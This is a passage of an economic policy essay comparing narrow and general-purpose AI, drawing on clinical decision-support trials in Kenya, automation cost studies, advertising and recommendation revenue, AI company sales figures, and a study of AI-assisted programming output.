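Before trying a language model, Penda tried a narrower tool, building decision trees for some common conditions into its medical records in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was also making other improvements at the time. The decision trees did not cover most of what patients came in with, and staff still made many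 mistakes in taking histories and diagnosing.

Penda then built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, giving the model instructions and Kenyan guidelines but no special medical training. AI Consult checks the notes while the clinical officer works, but the officer makes every decision. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for an optional suggestion and red for a serious concern, which the officer must look at before continuing.

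Korom and colleagues, who work mainly for Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 patient visits, some to staff who had the tool and some to staff who did not. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is roughly one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

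*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial in the same clinics, was a more rigorous test of whether the tool benefits patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients and counted how many had a treatment failure, such as unresolved symptoms or death, within 14 days. The rate was 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw count was slightly higher in the AI group (102 against 94).

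Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that with so few failures, a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

The benefit was limited partly because staff often did not fully follow the advice. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinical officers followed it completely in about 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The same difficulty arose in the American trial in which doctors with GPT-4 diagnosed little better than doctors without it. A more capable model would not necessarily help if staff ignored its advice too.

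Narrow tools might have caught some of the problems that AI Consult caught. One clinical officer described a baby who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate, she listened to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A simple alarm for abnormal heart rates could have prompted the same examination. But it is hard to write every such rule in advance, for every age and complaint, which is why Penda moved to a general model. Only the looser, tool-AI policy would let Penda keep using one.

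### Farm advice in many languages

Sending the Indian monsoon messages in five languages did not require a language model, because translators could prepare a short message once for everyone. Identifying a pest in a photograph is also a single prediction, and New Kerala's *How AI is Transforming Indian Farms* describes a national system that uses AI to detect infestations in 66 crops. But once a farmer knows which insect is eating her cotton, she may ask which spray she can afford and whether it will harm her goats.

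Chatbots can take questions like these. Kisan e-Mitra, the Indian government's voice chatbot, handles more than 8,000 queries a day, mostly about government payments, insurance and other schemes rather than farming. Farmer.Chat, from the nonprofit Digital Green, uses general language models that draw on a library of farming advice to answer questions. Singh and colleagues (2024) reported that it had answered over 300,000 questions from more than 15,000 farmers in four countries. These numbers show demand, but they don't measure whether the answers were right or harvests improved, so the evidence for farm chatbots is much weaker than for monsoon forecasts.

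Narrow forecasting tools and chatbots could work well together. Aitken and colleagues sent farmers probabilities instead of instructions because the right decision depends on a farmer's savings, soil and irrigation, which the forecasters did not know. A chatbot could ask the farmer about them. Saha and colleagues think the critical gap is turning climate information into advice for a particular field, which is an open-ended task even when a narrow tool makes the forecast.

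### The hope of 20% growth

All these benefits are much smaller than those Amodei hopes general AI could bring. His "dream scenario" is that developing economies grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions, perhaps with the help of "AI finance ministers and central bankers", and half from the spread of new technologies, including medical ones. He thinks this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years.

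Even on Amodei's assumptions, that is a little fast. He puts income per person in the region at about $2,000, and China's is around $13,000. If income per person grew by 20% a year, it would reach about $12,400 after ten years. But his 20% is growth in the whole economy. If the population grows by 2.5% a year, income per person would reach only about $9,700 in ten years and would take about 12 years to match China's current level. That would still be far faster than any large region has ever grown. As a precedent, he cites several East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, under human planners.

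New cures may not reach the poor, who already go without existing ones. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis with drugs since the 1950s, yet it killed about 1.2 million people in 2024. Amodei raises this problem himself, and he is less confident that AI can reduce poverty than that it can invent cures, because of corruption, weak institutions and people's distrust of treatments. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. His guess has some precedent, since health workers eliminated smallpox everywhere and mobile phones spread through Africa without charity.

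Delivery also depends partly on skill, which AI might supply. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, of the deaths in poorer countries that health care could have prevented, 60% are among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital. Some of them needed drugs or equipment that weren't there, but others needed a better diagnosis. A general model may be able to help with diagnosis more often than a collection of narrow ones.

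The same is true of Amodei's economic half. Planning a vaccination campaign or a country's export policy involves many problems with no single measure of success, so general AI should have an advantage. Much of that advantage might remain under the looser policy, since a finance minister could ask a passive model questions and make the decisions herself. The kind of AI that advised her would make little difference to whether she could get those decisions past a corrupt ministry.

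## Whether AI's value depends on generality: theory and the cost of specializing

Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic company, moved from decision trees to a general-purpose model because its patients had too many different complaints for anyone to build a tree for each. Much of the economy may be similarly varied. One economic theory also seems to favor general AI, because it attributes much of the growth of the past two centuries to a few technologies with very wide uses, such as electricity.

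### General-purpose technologies

In their 1995 theory, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg describe a general-purpose technology as one that spreads to many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts invention in the sectors that use it. Cheaper microchips, for example, made it worthwhile to invent digital cameras, and camera sales helped pay for better chips. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg write that most such technologies open up opportunities rather than offer complete solutions (quoted in David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, 1999).

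AI is probably a general purpose technology. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) used online job postings to compare emerging technologies and found that machine learning, together with related data science, was relatively likely to qualify. Economists have applied the label broadly, though. David and Wright worry that the list, which includes lasers and the factory system, may contain more revolutions than history has had time for.

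Training a neural network to improve a score is a method with many uses. Versions of it produced the program that reads Swedish mammograms, the plasma controller in Lausanne, and AlphaFold. None of these systems can do another's job. Machine learning can therefore be a general-purpose technology even if every system built with it is narrow. The theory does not settle the separate question of whether each system must be general to be valuable.

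A narrow component can also be used almost everywhere. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of SHA-256, a function that only turns files into short fingerprints but that virtually all complex modern software relies on.

### One motor for each machine

Electricity is the usual example of a general-purpose technology, but factories used it through specialized equipment. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the change. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use. When manufacturers began buying electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, they mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor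 drove 1,200 looms. Later, manufacturers gave each small group of machines a motor, and eventually they gave each machine its own.

That final change saved energy, but its larger benefit was that machines no longer had to stand in rows under a shaft. Managers could arrange them in the order of the work, in lighter single-story buildings, and could alter one department without stopping the others. According to David and Wright, total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Motors were only one cause. Firms had another reason to reorganize because mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before.

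This history fits the case for narrow AI fairly well, but specializing costs more for AI than it did for motors. A motor doesn't have to be designed for weaving to drive a loom, so a manufacturer could sell the same model to many industries. A network that inspects cloth has to be trained on pictures of cloth, which somebody has to collect and label.

It is also unclear which part of AI corresponds to the power station. Developers often make a specialized system by adapting a foundation model trained on broad data. If the foundation model is the power station and the specialized systems are the motors, a strict law that allowed only narrow AI could keep the motors but shut down the power station. The damage would depend on whether the law allowed foundation models that cover a single domain, such as images or weather.

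Finally, electricity could not help people invent the single-story factory or work out how to run it. A general model could do some of that kind of work by studying how a business operates, proposing a new arrangement and writing the software for it. If it did this well, it would speed up the inventions in other sectors that make a general-purpose technology valuable. A narrow tool improves the task it was built for but leaves people to redesign everything around it.

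### Why the payoff comes late

By Devine's figures, electric motors provided about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery in US factories in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory. Much of the delay was rational, because owners had little reason to scrap steam-era plants that still worked. As *The Agentic Economy* (2026) recounts, the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue more generally that a new general-purpose technology may at first coincide with weak productivity figures, because firms spend years redesigning work and building up software, skills and routines before any gains become visible.

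AI may be moving faster than electricity did. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) puts the time from breakthrough to first usable product at 14 years for electricity and six for both computing and AI. But these figures depend heavily on which product counts as first. The paper uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for AI, although phones were using neural networks to recognize speech years earlier. For electricity, it uses the Niagara transmission line of 1896, although Devine thinks factories probably first drove machines with electricity in 1883. The figures also exclude the wait for productivity gains, which for electricity lasted until the 1920s.

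In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, published "GPTs are GPTs", meaning that generative pre-trained transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies. They estimated that a language model alone could make about 15% of US work tasks much faster, and that software built on such models could raise the figure to around half. The paper is now mostly of historical interest, since it assessed the models of early 2023 and estimated what was possible, not what would be profitable. But by its estimates, most of the benefit of a general model depended on additional software.

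Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the same would be true of AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that it would spread over decades, because companies would still have to develop products, train staff and reorganize, and governments would have to adapt their laws. AI's capabilities may be general, they write, but people will have to make them useful in "a largely domain-specific way". General agents have become much more capable since then, but a better agent does not by itself change a hospital's rules on who may prescribe drugs.

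If they are right, the value of general AI would build up slowly, but that wouldn't necessarily increase the share narrow tools could deliver, because narrow tools have to spread too. A hospital has to choose, test and install a separate tool for each use, while one chatbot subscription covers many. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that 115 million Americans were using tools like ChatGPT in March 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. General AI may spread quickly where individuals can start using it on their own, and much more slowly where an organization has to change first.

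### The long tail of small tasks

Generality has another economic advantage, which is that many tasks are too small to justify a tool of their own. Suppose AI could do 1,000 tasks, and the k-th most valuable is worth $100 million ÷ k a year. The first is then worth $100 million, the tenth $10 million and the thousandth $100,000. Together they are worth:

$100 million × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ $749 million a year

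A company will build a narrow tool only if the task is worth at least as much as the tool costs. The table shows how much of the value narrow tools would cover at three different costs.

| Yearly cost of each tool | Tasks worth automating | Value covered | Share of all value | Left after paying for the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | $293 million | 39% | $193 million |
| $1 million | 100 | $519 million | 69% | $419 million |
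| $100,000 | 1,000 | $749 million | 100% | $649 million |

A general system that could do all 1,000 tasks would spread one cost over all of them. If narrow tools cost $1 million each, the general system would be the better buy if it cost less than $330 million a year, the difference between $749 million and $419 million. If narrow tools cost $100,000 each, the general system would have to cost less than $100 million.

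The result depends on how quickly value declines from one task to the next. If the k-th most valuable task were worth $100 million ÷ k², ten tools costing $1 million each would cover 94% of the total value, leaving little for a general system to add.

It also depends on what the general system costs for each additional task. Somebody may have to connect it to a company's records, test it and train the staff, and with industrial robots this kind of work can cost more than the machine. Suppose this work costs $500,000 a year per task. Only 200 tasks would then be worth automating, and the general system itself would have to cost less than about $69 million a year to beat narrow tools at $1 million each. A chatbot that an employee types questions into has almost no such costs, so it can be profitable even for very small tasks. An agent that updates patients' records needs much more preparation,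 so its advantage over narrow tools is smaller.

### What it costs to automate looking at things

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, studied the cost of specializing with real data. They used a US government database of occupations to identify 414 tasks that computer vision might do, such as checking products for defects or interpreting medical scans. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of adapting an existing vision model to reach that accuracy, and compared it with what firms pay people to do the task. The tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks.

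Svanberg and colleagues give checking ingredients in a small bakery as an example of a task that would not pay to automate. It takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 could save around $14,000 a year. But they estimate that a typical vision system costs $1.765 million to engineer and about $243,000 a year to maintain. At their 5% discount rate, that comes to roughly $2.9 million over five years, excluding data costs. The computing costs almost nothing, since an hour of cloud computing at $0.34 can process about 50 million images.

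The bakery could share the cost with others. By a rough calculation, about 45 such bakeries would together save enough to pay for the engineering. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that if one system could do each task for the whole country, 88% of the pay for vision tasks would be worth automating. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, used a different cost model and allowed firms to automate part of a task. Under that model, 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating if each firm needed its own system, and 96.7% if all the firms in an industry group could share one.

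Many tasks that look small are common ones spread across thousands of small firms. A company could sell the same narrow tool to all those firms, which weakens the long-tail argument considerably. A general system has a clearer advantage in tasks that are rare in the whole economy or differ from one firm to the next.

However, the 96.7% figure understates how hard sharing is. Svanberg and colleagues point out that a system for finding broken bones on X-rays may not find cancer on ultrasound scans, that firms are reluctant to release their data, and that vendors have to win over customers one by one. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs. No outside developer was likely to have enough pictures of those parts to train on. A general model that could compare each photograph with the company's catalog might not need this training,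 though it would have to be accurate enough for the manufacturer to send the right part.

Making AI cheaper expands automation less than one might expect. When Svanberg and colleagues lowered any one of the main costs within the range they tested, the share of vision work worth automating rose from 23% to at most 33%. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share reached only 49%. If the total cost of a system fell by half every year, about half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026, but if it fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the same researchers therefore expect automation to come in two phases, a disruptive one for tasks already worth automating and a slower one for the rest.

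By one measure, AI has become cheaper much faster than that. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. But in the vision study most of the expense was engineering, so AI that writes software could save more than cheaper models would. The small-team scenario gives an idea of the possible saving. Building a system would cost $165,000 and maintaining it about $123,000 a year, or roughly $0.7 million over five years, a quarter of the standard figure.

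It is not yet clear that AI reduces the cost of finished software nearly as much as it reduces the cost of writing code. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that coding activity rose by up to 180% with AI, but software releases rose by only 30%. Somebody still has to find out what the bakery needs and check that the system works.

The models that write this software are mostly general-purpose. This is a problem for the strict policy, but less so for the looser one, which allows passive models. If a general model would cut the yearly cost of a narrow tool from $1 million to $100,000, banning the model would reduce the share of value that narrow tools cover in the example above from 100% to 69%.

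### Whether specialists do better work

Some researchers prefer specialized systems because they expect them to perform better. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, start from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. An algorithm can therefore outperform others only by suiting the problem at hand. They add that when one network learns many tasks, the tasks can compete for its capacity and reduce its performance on each other (negative transfer). They cite AlphaFold as a system that benefited from concentrating on one subject.

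The theorem supports specialization less than it seems to, because it covers "all possible problems", including an enormous number with no pattern. The problems people care about have a lot in common, including language, arithmetic and physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. They also note that some large models send each query to specialized parts of the network. They see this as evidence for specialization, but it also means that a customer can get specialization by buying a general product.

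Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objects that human brains are extremely general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with limited time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Economically, an AI system would be valuable enough if it could do most of the work that people now pay for, even if it could not handle every computable problem.

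El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who argue for specialization, acknowledge that a result in statistics called Stein's paradox favors pooling data. It shows that someone estimating three or more quantities can reduce the total expected error by combining the data, even if the quantities are unrelated. The guarantee applies only to the total, so any single estimate may get worse. Similarly, a general model might be better on average over many tasks but worse than a specialist at predicting protein shapes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that pooling may take far more computing and gives attackers more opportunity to insert corrupted data.

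In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing one giant model with a "society" of small ones. Developers would train each model on carefully chosen material from one field, along with explicit maps of how the field's concepts relate. A request to evaluate a new drug might send the legal questions to one model and the biochemistry to another. Each request would use less energy because only the relevant models would run, and developers could update one model without retraining the others.

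However, the router that divides up the requests would be a small general-purpose model, which a strict law might forbid. Belova and colleagues also expect the society to approach the breadth of AGI as it gains specialists. By Aguirre's definitions, the combined system could then have strong generality even though nearly all its parts were narrow. The design is therefore mainly another way to build general AI, and its success would not show that the world can do without generality.

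### Mathematics and hurricanes

General models produced the major mathematical results of 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released it in November, according to Understanding AI's "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". By July, a counterexample found with the model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions, according to Terence Tao's "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample". Specialized systems had some earlier successes. AlphaGeometry, for example, solved Mathematical Olympiad-level problems by combining a formal language for geometry with a deduction program.

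General models have led in mathematics, even though the subject seems well suited to a specialist. It is well defined, and software such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, which gives developers a clear score to train on. General models may have had an advantage because a proof can draw on any branch of mathematics, and mathematicians explain most of their ideas in ordinary language. But nobody has shown that a model trained only on mathematics could not have done as well. Belova and colleagues think that language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, which already have rigorous abstractions to build on. If so, success in mathematics may not carry over to medicine or law.

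A strict law would have ruled out using Claude for the proof. The looser policy would have permitted a passive version of Claude, but that might not have been enough. According to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Claude far outpaced him near the end.

A specialized model leads in hurricane forecasting. Through September 6 of the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead, as Michael Lowry reported in "The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition". Weather data consist mostly of measurements, so training on more text probably does little to help a model predict a storm's path. Developers also have decades of records to train on, and they can check each new forecast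 within days.

Even a strict law would leave this model in use. But a general agent could be useful without beating the model, because it could run the model itself. *AGI is not a milestone* makes the same point about chess, where an agent that plays poorly can download a chess engine. A general agent could use the hurricane forecast to help plan an evacuation, which involves many decisions about roads, shelters and hospital patients. Without such an agent, emergency planners would have the same forecast but would have to do that work themselves, or with whatever narrow tools someone had thought worth building.

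## Where AI's commercial value has come from so far

Until about 2023, most of the money companies made with AI came from narrow systems that their customers rarely noticed. Online platforms trained them to choose advertisements, films and search results, while banks and delivery companies used them to catch fraud and plan routes. General-purpose models now earn large sums too, but their value is hard to compare with that of narrow systems because developers mostly sell general-purpose models as products, whereas companies usually build narrow systems for their own use.

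### How better predictions earn advertising money

Google's advertising revenue in 2025 was about $295 billion and Meta's about $196 billion, according to the companies' annual results. Advertisers often pay only when someone clicks, so the platform has to estimate how likely each person is to click on each ad. In simplified form, it ranks the ads by:

expected revenue per showing = price per click × probability of a click

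Suppose a shoe company offers $2.00 a click and a local gym offers $0.80. If the model predicts that a user has a 1% chance of clicking the shoe ad and a 3% chance of clicking the gym ad, showing them is worth 2.0 cents and 2.4 cents respectively, so the platform shows the gym ad. A worse model that put the gym ad's chance at 2% would value it at 1.6 cents and show the shoe ad instead, losing 0.4 cents. Over a billion such showings, the better model would earn an extra $4 million. Real auctions usually charge the winner less than its bid and also take into account factors such as ad quality.

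Click prediction has the kind of numerical score that Aguirre's argument requires, because each time an ad is shown, the user either clicks or doesn't, and the model gets another example to learn from. In *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), the company's engineers reported that combining two standard methods reduced prediction error by more than 3% compared with either alone, which they considered a significant gain. At Meta's present size, 1% more advertising revenue is worth about $2 billion a year. Better predictions don't always raise revenue in proportion, though, since an advertiser with a fixed budget may just spend it sooner.

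AI accounts for only part of this revenue, because newspapers and television sold advertising without it. A change Apple made in 2021 gives a rough idea of how much depends on prediction. Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta lost much of its data on what people did after seeing an ad. Meta's finance chief estimated the lost revenue at around $10 billion for 2022, or about 8% of the previous year's revenue. Meta still had its models and the rest of its data, so losing the models as well would presumably have cost more.

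### Films, fraud, prices and delivery routes

Recommendation systems work similarly, but predict what someone will watch or buy. In *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who worked at Netflix, estimated that personalization saved the company more than $1 billion a year, mainly by reducing cancellations. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues estimated that viewing would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended titles by popularity alone, but by only 4% if it went back to matrix factorization, an older machine-learning method. By that estimate, fairly simple narrow models could supply about two-thirds of the current system's benefit over popularity rankings.

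The figures for fraud are larger but harder to interpret. Visa said it blocked $40 billion of suspected fraud in the year to September 2023. Some of those payments were probably genuine, and card companies caught a good deal of fraud with hand-written rules before they adopted machine learning. The delivery company UPS has estimated that its route-planning software saves $300 million to $400 million a year. That software relies largely on mathematical optimization, so it counts as AI only under a broad definition.

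When a company uses a model to set prices, its gain can come partly at its customers' expense. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) used a randomized experiment at a recruitment website to train a model that set a different price for each business customer. They estimated that personalized prices would raise profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a group would be worse off, although more than 60% would pay less.

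The line between these systems and general AI is also becoming less clear. In 2025, Meta's engineers said they had trained GEM, a foundation model for advertising, on a scale similar to that of large language models. GEM passes on what it learns to the smaller models that choose the ads, and Meta credited it with 5% more conversions, such as purchases, on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook's main feed. GEM only predicts how people will respond to content and ads, so a strict narrow-only law could permit it if the law allowed single-domain foundation models. Google Search is a harder case. Google added a language model called BERT to its ranking system in 2019, and its general-purpose model Gemini now writes answers above many of the results, so some search advertising revenue depends on a model that a strict law would forbid.

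### What customers pay for general-purpose models

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing give the most reliable figures for sales of general-purpose models. The company's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts reduced the third-quarter figure by about $600 million, so revenue can understate how fast use is growing.

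Most of Anthropic's revenue came from charging for tokens, the small pieces of text and other data that a model processes, and a smaller part came from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. It blamed expensive short-term computing contracts and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

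OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter, up nearly 50% from the quarter before, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Growth then seems to have stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same rate as two months earlier.

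Anthropic and OpenAI count their sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and count the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI came from an attempt to apply Anthropic's method. The difference matters because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

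Programming is one of the main uses of AI that customers pay for. Anthropic (2026) said in February 2026 that Claude Code, its programming agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. That was about 18% of the company's total revenue of $14 billion a year (Walker, 2026). Programming's full share was probably higher, because other companies also sell coding tools that run on Claude.

OpenAI's executives told staff in July that the company's growth came from new models, an agent for office work and its programming agent, Codex (赵, *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话*, based on a transcript obtained by CNBC). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also reports that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025, while its sales to businesses more than doubled.

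A strict narrow-only law would end nearly all of these sales. The looser version would allow chatbots, but it might restrict Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files, run programs and correct their own mistakes over many steps. Much of the recent growth comes from products that even the looser version might restrict.

### Three kinds of value

Anthropic's revenue measures what customers spend on Claude. A company that spends $1 million presumably expects to gain more than that, but the revenue doesn't show how much it gained, if anything. Netflix's $1 billion, by contrast, is an estimate of the gain. Neither figure includes consumer surplus.

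Search is one of the few older services whose users can say what it is worth to them. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up various services. The median answer in 2017 for giving up all search engines for a year was $17,530. The table shows this figure alongside the 2026 survey of generative AI by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

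| Kind of value | Narrow systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from selling AI | often none, because many companies build systems for their own use | $17 billion at Anthropic and $10 billion at OpenAI in one quarter |
| Gain to the business using AI | more than $1 billion a year at Netflix, by its own estimate | no reliable total |
| Value to users beyond the price | median of $17,530 a year for all search engines | average of $124.50 a month, median of about $11 |

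The search figure greatly overstates what narrow AI contributes. It includes the value of finding web pages at all, which people could do before search engines used much machine learning. Search also has no obvious replacement, whereas people who give up chatbots can still use search. Still, the gap between the medians is so large that older online services, which attract less attention as AI, may well give the typical person more value than chatbots do.

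Learned ranking might add about $59 billion a year to Google's and Meta's advertising revenue. This rough estimate assumes that ranking contributes 12% of the total, the same proportion that recommendations contribute to viewing on Netflix, which is a different business. By comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI together have sales of about $108 billion a year, based on third-quarter revenue. But the $59 billion would cover only two companies and one use of narrow AI, and it would be mostly profit, whereas Anthropic spent more than it earned.

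### McKinsey's estimate, three years later

McKinsey estimated in 2023 that non-generative AI and analytics could be worth $11.0 trillion to $17.7 trillion a year, and that generative AI could be worth another $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion. The estimate is a consultancy's scenario of what businesses could gain, and it is still the best-known attempt to compare the two.

Companies have since found such gains hard to achieve. In a survey McKinsey published in 2025, only 39% of respondents said AI had affected their whole company's operating profit, and most of those attributed less than 5% of that profit to AI. The survey covered all kinds of AI, so its results don't support the $11 trillion figure any more than the $2.6 trillion one.

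McKinsey's estimate for generative AI also left out most of what agents can now do. McKinsey expected productivity gains in software engineering worth 20% to 45% of what companies spent on that work. Programmers now hand whole tasks to agents, and later studies of their output suggest that the range was too low for the amount of code written but perhaps about right for finished software. The ratio between McKinsey's two totals is therefore a poor guide to the share of AI's value that narrow tools could deliver today.

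### Marcus's case for specialized tools

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models, argued in *The New York Times* in October 2025 that the industry should concentrate on specialized tools. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he wrote that language models make things up and make mistakes, which may be one reason they had not produced the profits and productivity that many in the industry predicted. His examples of a better approach were from the self-driving car company Waymo and from Google DeepMind. He did not rule out AGI as a long-term goal.

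Marcus cited *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a study by MIT's NANDA initiative, as evidence of poor returns. The study found that 95% of companies with AI pilot projects got little or no return. It drew on interviews with 52 organizations, answers from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. The companies were not randomly sampled, and the researchers generally relied on what people told them without checking company accounts. They counted a project as successful only if it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a project that needed another year would have counted as a failure. NANDA also develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it had an interest in finding that existing tools fell short.

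The study's 95% figure referred to custom or task-specific generative AI. About 60% of organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use, so a quarter of the organizations that ran pilots succeeded. For general-purpose chatbots, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had put one into use, though they did not necessarily make money from it. The study is weak support for specialization, and if anything it suggests that general tools were easier to adopt. But the task-specific tools in the study mostly ran on language models, so their failures are little evidence against narrow tools such as AlphaFold or a fraud detector.

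Later sales also weaken his claim about returns. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times what it had been just before the article appeared, and most of it came from customers who pay by usage and can stop at any time. Some of them could still be experimenting, or hoping for gains they have not yet seen. Anthropic also depends heavily on its top five customers, who provide about a quarter of its revenue. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and those sales are poor evidence of a benefit to society.

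Marcus also cited a forecast that AI companies' revenue would fall $800 billion short of what they needed by the end of 2030. It is too early to test that forecast. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and MarketWatch reports that about half is due before the end of 2030. Even if such spending ruined investors, customers could still have benefited from the models, much as people kept using railways after the builders went bankrupt.

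### Twice as many code changes

If general-purpose models make businesses more productive, the gains should appear first in programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to check and add to the product.

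Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI tools, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Their cautious estimate is a 46% increase. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with experience. Two other statistical methods gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

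The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request nearly doubled in length. The share of pull requests that the company later reversed did not rise. But the gains were concentrated in newer code. In codebases from before 2022, the increase was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

Checking the work became the difficulty. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. This matters for the looser policy because, by Aguirre's definition, less human oversight means more autonomy. Requiring a person to check every change would have preserved oversight but probably reduced the gain.

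Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If a developer costs her company $15,000 a month, the tool pays for itself when it makes her about 6% more productive. If it made her 46% more productive, the company would get $6,900 of extra work for its $856, before the cost of additional reviewing. Anthropic's revenue would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which is closer to the truth.

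### More code, but little more software in use

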